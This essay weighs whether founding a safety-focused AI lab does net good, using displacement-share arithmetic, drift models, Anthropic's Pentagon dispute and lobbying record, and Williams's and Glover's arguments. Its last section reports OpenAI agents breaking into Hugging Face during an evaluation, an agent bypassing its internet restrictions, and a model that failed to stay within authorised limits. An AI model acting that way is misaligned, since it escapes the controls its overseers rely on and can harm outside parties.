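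How much a lab's chip purchases displace its rivals' depends on the period considered. Suppose a lab buys 100 chips when factories are working at full capacity. Rivals get 100 fewer, so the displacement share is 100%. If the extra demand leads manufacturers to build 60 more chips over the next three years, rivals end up with only 40 fewer, and the share is 40%. Founders who look only at this year's shortage will overestimate how much they displace over several years.

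A careful lab may also take mostly ordinary work from its rivals, because the most dangerous customers will go elsewhere if it turns them away. Suppose this ordinary work does 80 units of harm per dollar, compared with the rivals' average of 100. The break-even share for a lab at −75 is then 75/80, or about 94%. Turning away dangerous customers still does some good if it delays them or raises their costs, but founders can't count all the harm of an average rival as harm they have prevented.

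### The Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon searched publicly for a replacement for Anthropic. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, dating from July 2025, and lost it over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Thubron explains in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose.

Anthropic refused to give way, and early in 2026 the Pentagon cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Defence contractors must now certify that they do not use Anthropic's models in military work. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that, within hours of the Pentagon's response, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

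The Pentagon still had access to a frontier model after Anthropic refused, so displacement was almost complete for this customer. A refusal by a lab in this position may change who supplies a customer more than what the customer can do. The case is weaker evidence about founding a lab, because OpenAI had years of experience and a product ready to sell by 2026, whereas a company that would have replaced Anthropic in 2021 might have needed years to catch up.

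The dispute is also less clear as evidence that OpenAI, the replacement, was more careless. OpenAI said that it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics replied that its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI within hours of rejecting Anthropic, which suggests that it found OpenAI's terms more acceptable. But the choice may have been partly political. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary of the litigation by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a California court found in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

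The episode does support the claim that a lab can remain more careful than a rival after some drift. Anthropic narrowed its promise to delay dangerous models at about the same time as it gave up the contract and accepted a long legal fight to keep its two limits on military use. Weakening one commitment did not lead the company to weaken all of them.

Anthropic lost in one of the two courts on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate supply chain designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the designation depends "on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that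 on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because of three earlier reversals.

The argument for founding Anthropic seems to count against its refusal of the Pentagon's terms. If a careful lab should enter a dangerous business because somebody worse will otherwise do the work, it seems that it should also accept those terms because somebody worse would otherwise supply the models. The same reasoning could be used to justify every later concession. A lab at −75 could drop to −90 to keep a customer from a rival at −100, then to −95 to keep the next one, and still be better than its replacement at each step. By this argument, it would have no reason to stop until it was no better than the rival.

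A lab can avoid this slide if it considers how a concession will affect more than the contract in question. Customers, employees and other governments learn from one concession how to get the next. Refusal can also have wider benefits. Axios notes that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon, which suggests that refusing one customer can attract others. But these effects are harder to predict than the loss of $200 million, so managers who decide each case separately will tend to underestimate them.

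### When every lab drifts

The comparison so far has held rivals fixed at −100, but replacements drift too. A price war, a shortage of capital or a demanding government can weaken safety at every lab at once. This correlated drift makes the gap between a lab and its rivals a poor guide to whether founding the lab did good.

Suppose competition takes the new lab from −75 to −95 units per dollar and its rivals from −100 to −120. The lab is still 25 units better per dollar, but the break-even displacement share has risen from 75% to about 79%. Looking only at the gap would miss that, with a share of 78%, the lab's net effect has gone from +3 to −1.4 per dollar.

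If the rivals drift much further than the lab, however, the case for having founded it is stronger, even though the lab has drifted and the world is in more danger. With the lab at −80 and the rivals at −120, the break-even share is about 67%. The founders therefore need to predict how far other companies will drift as well as their own. They also need to know how closely the lab's drift is connected to its rivals' drift, because a lab that drifts only when its rivals do is a much better prospect than one that drifts alone.

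Some labs have tied their safeguards to their rivals' conduct in writing. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the version of April 2025, the company considers what it should do if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it could then adjust its own requirements in that area, on these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
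- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this.

The reasoning is about marginal risk, the risk a company adds to what already exists. Criminals who can get help with a cyberattack from one company's model lose little when another company's model refuses them. In the same document, OpenAI also tells staff to consider the risk from other companies' models when they judge whether its safeguards are sufficient.

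The conditions are meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and public acknowledgement in particular would let outsiders object. But a company can meet the requirement to stay safer than a careless rival while weakening its own safeguards a great deal. Imagine three equally capable models, from three companies, whose safeguards block 95%, 90% and 40% of dangerous requests. If the two careful companies relax theirs to 50%, they are still more protective than the third. If a regulator then forces the third company up to 95%, criminals can turn to the two companies that used to be careful, unless those companies have tightened their safeguards again.

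Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) contains a broader qualification. The company writes that its adoption of the protocols "may depend" on whether others across the field adopt similar ones. It recommends security levels for different kinds of dangerous model, but says these will have limited social value unless the whole field applies them. It stresses that the field must act as a whole on models that could fully automate AI research, where the potential harm is greatest and strong security is most expensive.

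This view is reasonable because protecting one company's model weights does little against a thief who can steal an equally capable model from another company. Google DeepMind (2025) called this a "collective-action problem" in its announcement. Everyone would be safer if all the labs paid for strong security, but each gains less from paying if the others don't. Anthropic adopted similar reasoning in 2026 when it made its remaining commitments to delay depend on what competitors do.

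These clauses are evidence that labs expect to respond to one another, but they do not prove that any lab has lowered a safeguard for this reason. The clauses can also change. A later version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still says that some protections have much less value unless other labs adopt them, but it omits the sentence about Google DeepMind's own adoption depending on theirs. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting its framework after a series of security incidents.

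Labs also create some of the pressure they describe. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the race was the companies' own fault because they had stalled regulation when they could have pushed to make their voluntary commitments law. A founder can't treat competition as a given if the new lab will add to it or lobby against the rules that would limit it.

A new lab's small effect on its rivals can outweigh everything else in the comparison, because the rivals together are much larger than the lab. Suppose that without the lab, the rivals would spend $10 at −100 per dollar, for a total of −1,000. The new lab spends $1 at −75 and has a displacement share of 80%, so the rivals spend $9.20.

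| Effect of the new lab on its rivals | Rivals' total | New lab | Overall total | Change from −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −920 | −75 | −995 | +5 |
| 1% more harmful per dollar | −929.2 | −75 | −1,004.2 | −4.2 |
| 1% less harmful per dollar | −910.8 | −75 | −985.8 | +14.2 |

A lab loses the whole gain from displacing its rivals if it makes them just over half a per cent worse, but it can do good even with a fairly low displacement share if it makes them slightly better. Amodei calls improvement through example a "race to the top", but Dubach points out that the similar safety frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind may all be responses to the same regulatory pressure. The Pentagon dispute could make rivals worse. The appeals court counted the restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude as grounds for the government's fear, so any company that sells to the military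 now has a reason to build fewer restrictions into its models.

### Whether Anthropic sped up AI

The formula −75 + 100s covers only part of the harm from the lab's entry, the extra development that the lab does itself. It leaves out whether the lab speeds up other companies, which is the main dispute about Anthropic's record.

Critics begin with what Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI. According to Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer when researchers thought a few dozen chips was a lot. Some colleagues preferred to grow more gradually. Four of Anthropic's seven founders also helped write a 2020 paper on "scaling laws", which describe how models predictably improve as data, computing power and model size increase. Competitors could learn from the paper that spending more would probably produce better models.

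This is evidence that the founders were willing to accelerate AI, but not of the effect that founding Anthropic had. It may even count in favour of founding, because if they had stayed, OpenAI would have kept the people who were best at making models larger and might have advanced even faster. But if they would otherwise have left for safety research or government, founding a second company that trained large models did more to accelerate AI.

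The evidence from after 2021 is more relevant. Hao reports that the founders felt they had to leave OpenAI quickly because frontier models were becoming more expensive to train, so from the outset they planned to compete at the frontier. In 2023, a leaked presentation to investors described a model ten times more capable than the best then available, at a cost of $1 billion over 18 months. That year Anthropic offered customers a model that could read about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT. In October 2024, it released an early system that could operate a computer by itself, ahead of its main rivals. One of the company's harshest critics accepts that none of these was a major advance on the state of the art. But they gave rivals something to match, and a rumour of an Anthropic launch had reportedly hurried OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT.

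Anthropic's defenders can reply that ChatGPT did far more to start the boom than anything Anthropic released. On Hao's account, ChatGPT led Google's leaders to declare a "code red", and Chinese companies and investors began funding enormous models only after it came out. Anthropic had its own model in 2022 and held it back. If a rumour about Anthropic led OpenAI to release ChatGPT a few weeks or months sooner, Anthropic is responsible for that lost time, and OpenAI for the rest.

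This defence of Anthropic weakens the replacement argument in general, because OpenAI was also founded for safety. Its leaders thought that somebody else would soon build large language models if they did not. Hao concludes that nobody else was ready to spend so much until OpenAI had shown that the spending was worthwhile. Google had invented the transformer, the design these models depend on, but its managers had declined to pool their computing power for one giant model. If Hao is right, OpenAI displaced little when it entered, and most of its early work was additional. A lab that enters a crowded field later should displace more and accelerate less. That is a better position than OpenAI's in 2015, but the lab will also find it harder to influence companies that already have their own plans.

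Some people question whether acceleration was harmful at all. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, argues that slower development would have left a "hardware overhang", a large stock of chips that developers could suddenly use once they learned how, and that progress would then have come in a more abrupt and disruptive jump. He guesses that avoiding this was worth more than all the extra safety research a delay would have allowed. Critics answer that labs' use of chips also leads manufacturers to make more of them, so early spending may enlarge the stock that a later breakthrough can use. Nobody has measured either of these opposing effects, but the overhang argument is suspiciously convenient for a developer, since it could justify almost any amount of haste.

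Another way to defend Anthropic is to accept that it sped up AI somewhat and compare today's frontier with one that had only OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One defender doubts that, without Anthropic, government testers would have had as much cooperation or safety research would have had the prospect of hundreds of billions of dollars in funding, but is still uncertain whether Anthropic has done good on balance. That uncertainty seems right. Based on the record, Anthropic very likely sped up AI to some extent, but estimates range from a slight effect to a decisive one, depending on what one assumes OpenAI would have done with the same people.

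### "If I don't, someone else will"

Even if every number favoured the lab, some philosophers would not consider the matter settled. Bernard Williams described a similar choice in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. In his example, a man named George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He has poor health and small children, and cannot find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such objection and will pursue the research with more zeal.

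George's displacement share is 100%. If he does 75 units of harm where the other man would do 100, taking the job prevents 25 units of harm and gives his family an income. Williams thinks a utilitarian, someone who judges acts by how much they add to total well-being, must regard taking the job as obviously right, but he himself thinks it would be wrong.

Williams objects to what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. A utilitarian who accepts this idea has to treat George's research and the other chemist's research as different only in their results. George's lifelong opposition to such weapons then counts as only one preference among many, and he must set it aside because of what another person happens to want. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, since it cuts him off from the convictions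 his actions are supposed to come from.

Founders might try to answer the objection by giving extra weight to harm they do themselves. If they count it 1.2 times as heavily as harm they fail to prevent, the break-even share for a lab at −75 rises from 75% to 90%. But Williams rejects merely adding such convictions to the calculation. He wants people to understand why they object to an act before they decide whether a calculation can overrule the objection.

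The strength of his argument therefore depends on the founder. A researcher who believes nobody should build superintelligence is in much the same position as George. Someone whose main ambition is to build it safely gives up no such conviction by starting a lab, so the appeal to integrity is weakest for the people most likely to become founders.

George also has several advantages over the founders. He fills a post that already exists, while they create new ones. He can work slowly, whereas a lab that works slowly will lose its place at the frontier. If he regrets his decision, he can resign, and the laboratory will be no larger than if he had never joined. Founders who resign leave behind a company with staff, investors and trained models, which may drift further without them. George also hears about his rival's zeal from someone who doesn't need to use it to raise money.

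Williams admits that examples like his can arbitrarily restrict the choices available, and accounts of the founding decision often do the same. People who might found a lab could instead do research outside one, advise a government or campaign for regulation. The zero point in the expected-value calculation has to include whatever good they would do in these ways.

Jonathan Glover considered the excuse in terms of consequences. His 1975 paper, cited here in its Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), begins with a weapons scientist who admits that it would be better if his country did no such research but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he doesn't. Glover distinguishes acts that make no difference from acts whose difference is too small to notice. Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2019) summarize the paper.

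To show that small differences count, Glover imagines 100 villagers, each about to eat a lunch of 100 beans. If 100 bandits each take a whole plate, each deprives one villager of lunch. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, all the villagers still go hungry, although no villager could notice what any one bandit took. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for the equivalent of one lunch. He calls this the principle of divisibility: when many acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act counts as a fraction of that harm, not zero.

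The principle applies to the part of a lab's activity that displaces nobody, and to clauses that let companies relax their safeguards when the added risk is not "meaningful". Suppose five companies each ignore any increase in risk below 2%, and each relaxes a safeguard, raising the risk of a catastrophe by 1%. Each change is below the threshold, but together they raise the risk by about 5%.

Divisibility helps less with George's case, because his refusal would leave the amount of weapons research the same or greater. Glover's argument about "spirals", in which one person's act changes what others do, is more useful here. A party that loses votes looks like a lost cause and so loses more. Similarly, a well-known researcher who refuses to build frontier models may make it easier for others to refuse, and one who founds a lab may persuade others that the work is respectable. Such effects lower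 the displacement share, because some people who would have replaced the researcher will decide not to.

Glover is less impressed by the question "what if everyone did that?", because the answer depends on how one describes the act. But something close to everyone doing it has happened with AI labs. OpenAI's founders did not trust Google's DeepMind with the technology, and Anthropic's founders did not trust OpenAI. Each group could say it would be more careful than the leading lab of the time, and each became a competitor that the next group could cite as a reason to start another lab.

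## When partial drift does more harm than open abandonment

A lab whose founders distrusted the existing companies starts with a reputation for caution, and it may keep that reputation after it becomes less cautious. People who would be wary of an openly commercial company may still trust a partly drifted lab enough to work for it, take its advice on legislation or copy its policies. If their trust does enough harm, the lab is worse than one that has openly abandoned safety. In the value functions considered so far, a lab gets steadily worse as it drifts, so they exclude this possibility.

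The value function is then non-monotone, falling as drift increases and rising again near abandonment. The value rises there because nobody relies on the lab any more, even though its conduct is no better.

### Staff who would not join a commercial lab

Holden Karnofsky says in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that many of Anthropic's best people are there because they want it to spend effort on safety. He advises the company on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, is married to its president, and says he is not neutral.

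A lab's reputation does harm here only if it misleads recruits who would have done something better elsewhere. Suppose 100 researchers join a lab with a drift of 0.5 because they think it is loyal to its mission, and the lab assigns 40 of them to safety and 60 to making models more capable. If all 100 would otherwise have done safety research outside the labs, the field loses 60 safety researchers, even though the lab can truthfully advertise 40 safety hires. If they would otherwise have joined rivals that assigned only 10 of them to safety, the field gains 30.

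Some recruits join a lab knowing the risks. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains why he was leaving a grant-maker, where he had studied AI risk for years, to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He puts the probability that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

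Carlsmith joined anyway because he thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. Frontier companies can set an example in how they test for danger, share credible evidence of it, and support suitable regulation, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He also thinks his own job could be worth doing even if the company did harm overall. But he accepts that Anthropic may be absorbing too much of the field's safety talent, and that people like him may encourage "wrongful amounts of trust" in the company by joining.

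Carlsmith is not a typical recruit. One safety researcher outside Anthropic thinks many of its staff trust their leaders' word too readily, though the same researcher thinks it was probably good that the company advanced the frontier. This is only an impression, and nobody seems to have measured how many employees would leave if they knew more.

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because less worried people would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome a slower pace in itself but thinks the loss of safety work inside the labs would outweigh it. Safety-minded employees can also restrain their employer. Even one of Anthropic's harshest critics says that staff objections made the company soften its opposition to a California safety bill.

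### Legislators who feel reassured

A lab's reputation can weaken the law only if legislators give its objections extra weight and the provisions they drop were worth keeping. The lab doesn't have to oppose more provisions than its rivals do. Suppose a commercial lab objects to all ten provisions of a bill, and legislators give each objection a weight of 1. A trusted lab objects to only four, but legislators give each of its objections a weight of 3. The trusted lab then puts more pressure on legislators to weaken the bill, 12 units to 10, although it supports the other six provisions.

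The critic just mentioned published a long case against Anthropic in November 2025, much of it about lobbying. In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. Anthropic asked legislators not to penalise companies unless harm had occurred or was imminent, and to focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". It also opposed a new state agency with power to set safety requirements.

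Anthropic argued that the science was too young, and said that applying its own safety policy to its first product launch had uncovered many ambiguities. This is a sensible argument for flexible rules, but a weaker one for making the state wait for a disaster before acting against a company that ignores its own plan.

By the critic's count, legislators fully accepted five of Anthropic's requests, partly accepted three and rejected one. Anthropic then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally support it. The governor vetoed the bill. The critic concludes that Anthropic had tried to kill it, but the letters prove only that the company wanted a weaker bill. An Anthropic employee replied that the company was trying to turn a strong bill that had no chance of becoming law into a weaker one that could pass. The governor's veto of even the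 amended version gives that reply some support.

Other public statements give the critic a stronger case. Dario Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that the law should require testing and auditing. In 2025 he opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but argued that such laws should be "narrowly focused on transparency". The same year Jack Clark, another co-founder, warned that New York's RAISE Act could expose smaller companies to multi-million-dollar fines. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, so the warning was misleading.

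It is unclear whether Anthropic's reputation made any of this more effective. The critic accepts that other AI companies behaved worse over SB 1047 and that investors and others ran most of the campaign against it. New York passed a version of the RAISE Act despite Clark's warning. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, a later California bill that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

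People inside a safety-minded lab can also alarm legislators. In September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone, put the chance above 10% within a decade, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Senator Bernie Sanders then said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, according to a second Fortune report (2026). Sanders already wanted AI regulation, so the warnings may have changed little, but an openly commercial lab would probably employ fewer people willing to give them.

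### Weakened policies that others copy

When a lab known for caution drops a safety rule, rivals can claim that even the experts consider it unworkable. If an openly commercial lab dropped the same rule, few people would take this as a sign that the rule was unnecessary. The cautious lab's decision does harm if rivals would otherwise have kept stronger rules, or if legislators would have required them.

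OpenAI and Google DeepMind imitated Anthropic's first RSP in their own frameworks, but that RSP was stricter than the later version. Both companies had tied their safeguards to their rivals' conduct by April 2025, ten months before Anthropic did the same. So Anthropic's retreat cannot have caused those clauses, though it may discourage both companies from removing them.

Imitation by legislators may matter more. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, says most AI regulation that has passed or looks likely to pass borrows heavily from them. He regards this as one of their main successes, and without them the laws might be weaker still. But legislators may also copy the policies after they have been weakened. A law modelled on the 2026 RSP could leave out the general duty to pause that the 2023 version contained.

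### The case against trusting Anthropic

The critic argues more broadly that Anthropic's leaders drop commitments that become inconvenient, and that the company's governance is too weak to stop them. The critic therefore wants employees to demand better governance or consider giving up work that makes models more capable. Some of the supporting claims are easier to check than others.

| Claim | What the public record shows |
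|---|---|
| Anthropic dropped a promise to plan for a pause | Partly right. The 2023 policy promised to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause. The next version promised only to prepare procedures for one |
| It dropped a promise to define tests for each safety level in advance, and did not announce this | The promise is gone. Anthropic's change history dates the decision to March 2025, but the critic says the text had disappeared the previous October |
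| It weakened protection against insiders just before the standard applied | Right about the timing, but the change history does list the change |
| Some departing staff had to sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that they had signed | A co-founder admitted in July 2024 that the company had used non-disparagement agreements, and said it would not enforce them. He called some of them unclear about secrecy, but a former employee said his was explicit |
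| Directors chosen by Anthropic's trust may be unable to dismiss the chief executive | Unknown, because it depends on an unpublished agreement with investors |
| Amodei assured early investors that Anthropic would not push the frontier | No public document contains the promise. The claim rests on recollections of private conversations |

Anthropic did most of the things that the critic says its documents show. The critic's claims about private conversations, including some about lobbying in Europe and Washington, are much harder to judge because the critic does not name the sources.

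One reader with experience in the field objected that "untrustworthy" doesn't specify a standard of comparison. It could mean less reliable than other AI companies, than companies in general, or than an ideal safety lab. The binary model has the same weakness. Someone deciding whether to work for Anthropic needs to know which promises the company is likely to keep, and under how much pressure.

The critic answers that if Anthropic's leaders were simply learning, their changes of mind would sometimes lead to stricter commitments and sometimes to looser ones, but the changes nearly always move towards what a less responsible company would do. This pattern is real evidence, though weaker than it looks. Karnofsky says that companies made some unreasonable early promises, such as costly defences against a lone terrorist stealing a model. Even an honest company that promises too much at first will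 mostly loosen its promises as it learns. The critic was also collecting failures, and so had less reason to list improvements, such as the extra security staff that Karnofsky says Anthropic took on because of its scaling policy.

Karnofsky argues in defence that nobody should trust an AI company because of one pledge or one governance mechanism. He would instead list 20 things Anthropic has done and compare them with its competitors' conduct. He says people who cannot do this need not trust any AI company. He also says that he and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, never meant scaling policies to promise a pause regardless of competitors, and that their original proposal contained an escape clause. In July 2025 he already wanted to remove "some of this unilateral pause stuff".

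This may be a good defence of Anthropic's conduct, but not of its reputation. Many people understood the policy as a firm promise, and they had reason to. In 2024 Hubinger described the company's strategy as writing commitments that would ensure it did not contribute to catastrophic risk, then building and releasing models only within those commitments. If Karnofsky is right about what the policies were for, outsiders trusted Anthropic to do something that one of the idea's designers never expected of it.

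### The effect on expected value

Suppose the founders keep the probabilities from the earlier five-point example, and the value of the lab's conduct alone falls in a straight line from +10 at no drift to −10 at abandonment. Suppose also that the lab deserves its reputation up to a drift of 0.25, but misplaced trust does 12 units of harm at 0.5 and 9 units at 0.75, where some people have noticed the drift. Misplaced trust does no harm at abandonment, because everyone knows the lab has given up its mission.

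| Degree of drift | Probability | Conduct alone | With misplaced trust | With half that trust removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| 0.25 | 35% | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0 | −12 | −6 |
| 0.75 | 10% | −5 | −14 | −9.5 |
| 1 | 10% | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Expected value | | +2.25 | −1.65 | +0.30 |

Including the harm from misplaced trust makes the sum 2 + 1.75 − 3 − 1.4 − 1 = −1.65. Founders who considered only the lab's conduct would wrongly go ahead, even though they had not underestimated how likely or how bad abandonment would be.

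Because partial drift can now be worse than abandonment, some earlier advice also fails. The founders can no longer find a lower limit for the expected value by counting every shortfall as abandonment. A last resort that only stops a lab from abandoning its mission can backfire too, because it may preserve just enough safety work to maintain the lab's reputation. If a trust holds drift at 0.75 when it would otherwise have reached 1, and this shifts 10 percentage points of probability, the expected value falls by 0.4.

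These results depend on the lab abandoning its mission openly. A lab that secretly stopped caring about safety would keep its reputation and could do more harm than any lab in the table. The harm comes from the gap between what people believe about a lab and what it does. Partial drift matters because a lab can easily maintain this gap when some of its safety work is real.

### Disclosure and audits

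Most harm from drift does not depend on what outsiders know. An inadequately tested model is just as dangerous after a newspaper reports the problem, unless somebody acts on the report. The harm from misplaced trust is an exception. It shrinks as soon as people learn how the lab behaves, because recruits can then go elsewhere and legislators can discount the lab's advice.

Founders can therefore improve the value function without making the lab any more loyal. In the example, misplaced trust lowers the value by 3.9 units on average. Disclosure that removes half of this trust raises the expected value to +0.30, and removing about 42% is enough to break even. If disclosure also reduces the value by 0.2 units at every degree of drift, because it takes staff time and reveals secrets to rivals, removing half the misplaced trust still gives an expected value of +0.10.

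The information has to be about the lab's own conduct, because a general warning about AI does not show whether a particular lab gives its safety team the chips it promised. Karnofsky says he constantly tells people that AI is terrifying, with little effect, and expects that little would change if everyone in the industry said what they thought. He may be right about such general warnings. Employees know how their own lab behaves, but they are often not free to say. Anthropic's old severance agreements could have hidden the evidence that recruits needed. Carlsmith negotiated the right to write freely about AI, but he needs the company's approval to write specifically about his work there.

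An outside auditor can fill the gap only with access to unflattering records and the right to publish what they contain. Otherwise, the audit may give people another reason to trust the lab. If a superficial audit increases the harm from misplaced trust by a fifth, the expected value in the example drops from −1.65 to −2.43, so having no audit would be better than having a superficial one.

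## How drift grows, stops or reverses over time

The calculations so far assign each possible lab a single, fixed degree of drift. A real lab can be loyal to its mission in its third year and careless in its eighth, or drift and then recover. Founders therefore need some idea of how drift changes from year to year, and of how far the lab will have drifted when its conduct matters most.

### Drift at the moment of greatest danger

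A lab's safety commitments matter most when it has a model that could cause a catastrophe. Suppose one lab is fully loyal for nine years and abandons its mission in the tenth, while another spends all ten years at a drift of 0.3. The first lab's average drift is only 0.1, so it is more loyal by that measure. But if the first potentially catastrophic models arrive in the tenth year, the first lab will have a drift of 1 when it matters most, compared with 0.3 for the second.

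A lab's early years still matter, because safety research it published while it kept to its mission stays useful and any acceleration it caused stays harmful. But averaging the lab's conduct over its lifetime gives a quiet year with a weak model the same weight as the most dangerous year. Drift is also likely to coincide with danger, because more capable models attract more money and fiercer rivals, which tend to put the most pressure on a lab's promises at about the time they are needed.

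### A three-state model

A simple model with invented numbers shows how small yearly risks add up. Each year a lab is loyal, partly drifted or abandoned, and it moves between these states with fixed chances:

- A loyal lab has a 15% chance of becoming partly drifted.
- A partly drifted lab has a 5% chance of becoming loyal again and a 10% chance of abandoning its mission.
- An abandoned lab never comes back.

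A lab that starts loyal has an 85% chance of being loyal after one year and a 15% chance of being partly drifted. The second year works like this:

- Loyal: 0.85 × 85% + 0.05 × 15% = 73%.
- Partly drifted: 0.15 × 85% + 0.85 × 15% = 25.5%.
- Abandoned: 0.10 × 15% = 1.5%.

Repeating the step gives the figures for later years. In the last column, a loyal lab is worth +10, a partly drifted one 0, and one that has abandoned its mission −10.

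| Years since founding | Loyal | Partly drifted | Abandoned | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% | 0% | +8.5 |
| 2 | 73% | 25.5% | 1.5% | +7.2 |
| 5 | 49% | 40% | 11% | +3.8 |
| 10 | 29% | 39% | 32% | −0.2 |

The lab's expected value averages about +3.7 over all ten years, which seems to favor founding it, but the relevant figure is −0.2 if the danger comes in the tenth year. For founders who think the danger is equally likely to come in the fifth or tenth year, the expected value is +1.8, the average for those two years. The decision to found the lab therefore depends partly on a forecast of when AI will become dangerous, and founders who expect this soon have less drift to worry about.

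The model's main weakness is that the chances of moving from one degree of drift to another never change. In the model, a lab that has been partly drifted for nine years is as likely to recover as one that reached that state last month, which is hard to believe.

### How drift feeds on itself

Drift can change who works at a lab. Suppose 40 of its 100 senior staff would object to a rushed launch, and managers normally give way when at least 30 object. If the managers overrule the objectors once and 12 resign, the remaining 28 are too few to stop the next launch, unless the lab replaces those who left with equally stubborn people. Jan Leike left OpenAI in this way and joined Anthropic within weeks.

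Investors also gain influence as a lab grows. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, it used a power designed to resist commercial pressure. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable shares, got him reinstated in five days. Employees can act as a check on investors, but a weaker one when they hold shares themselves.

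Anthropic's employees now have a very large financial stake in the company. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the combined holdings of the 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each, though the shares are surely spread unevenly. A 5% fall in the share price would reduce the average holding by about $2.2 million on paper. Each of the seven founders holds more than $20 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but the pledge is voluntary, and a lower share price would also reduce the value of what they could give.

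In the three-state model, self-reinforcement makes a partly drifted lab less likely to recover and more likely to abandon its mission. If the yearly chance of recovery falls from 5% to 2% and the yearly chance of abandonment rises from 10% to 20%, the share of labs that have abandoned their mission after ten years rises from 32% to 52%, and the expected value drops to about −2.9.

### What can bring a lab back

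A lab recovers from drift when someone with power over it has a reason to change its course, such as an accident, a new law, a customer's complaint or a staff revolt.

Money can help too, because a lab that is short of it cannot afford to wait. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the company's prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. That could sustain it through a long pause. But he also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which it can pay for only if sales grow rapidly.

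One cautious decision is weak evidence of recovery, because even a partly drifted lab makes some. A lab has recovered if it has become more likely to choose safety the next time safety requires a sacrifice. Events at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 allow a rough test of this.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. On 20 September, an agent in another training run bypassed its internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped a much wider range of work on its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Soon afterwards it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra,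 which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

How much this should change an observer's mind depends on whether the two pauses and the shelved release were independent decisions. Suppose the observer starts with a 10% belief that OpenAI has recovered, and thinks that a recovered lab puts safety first in 90% of conflicts with profit and a partly drifted one in 30%. The chance of recovery rises to 75% if the three decisions were independent, but only to 25% if they were all one reaction to the same alarming summer.

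The pauses look more like a single reaction, because both followed security failures. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the model reached the public. But by late November, when Mowshowitz mentioned them in *AI #196*, the company had released newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. If OpenAI had fixed the fault by then, it had delayed a product for safety's sake, as its founders would have wanted; otherwise, it had only postponed the risk by a month or two.

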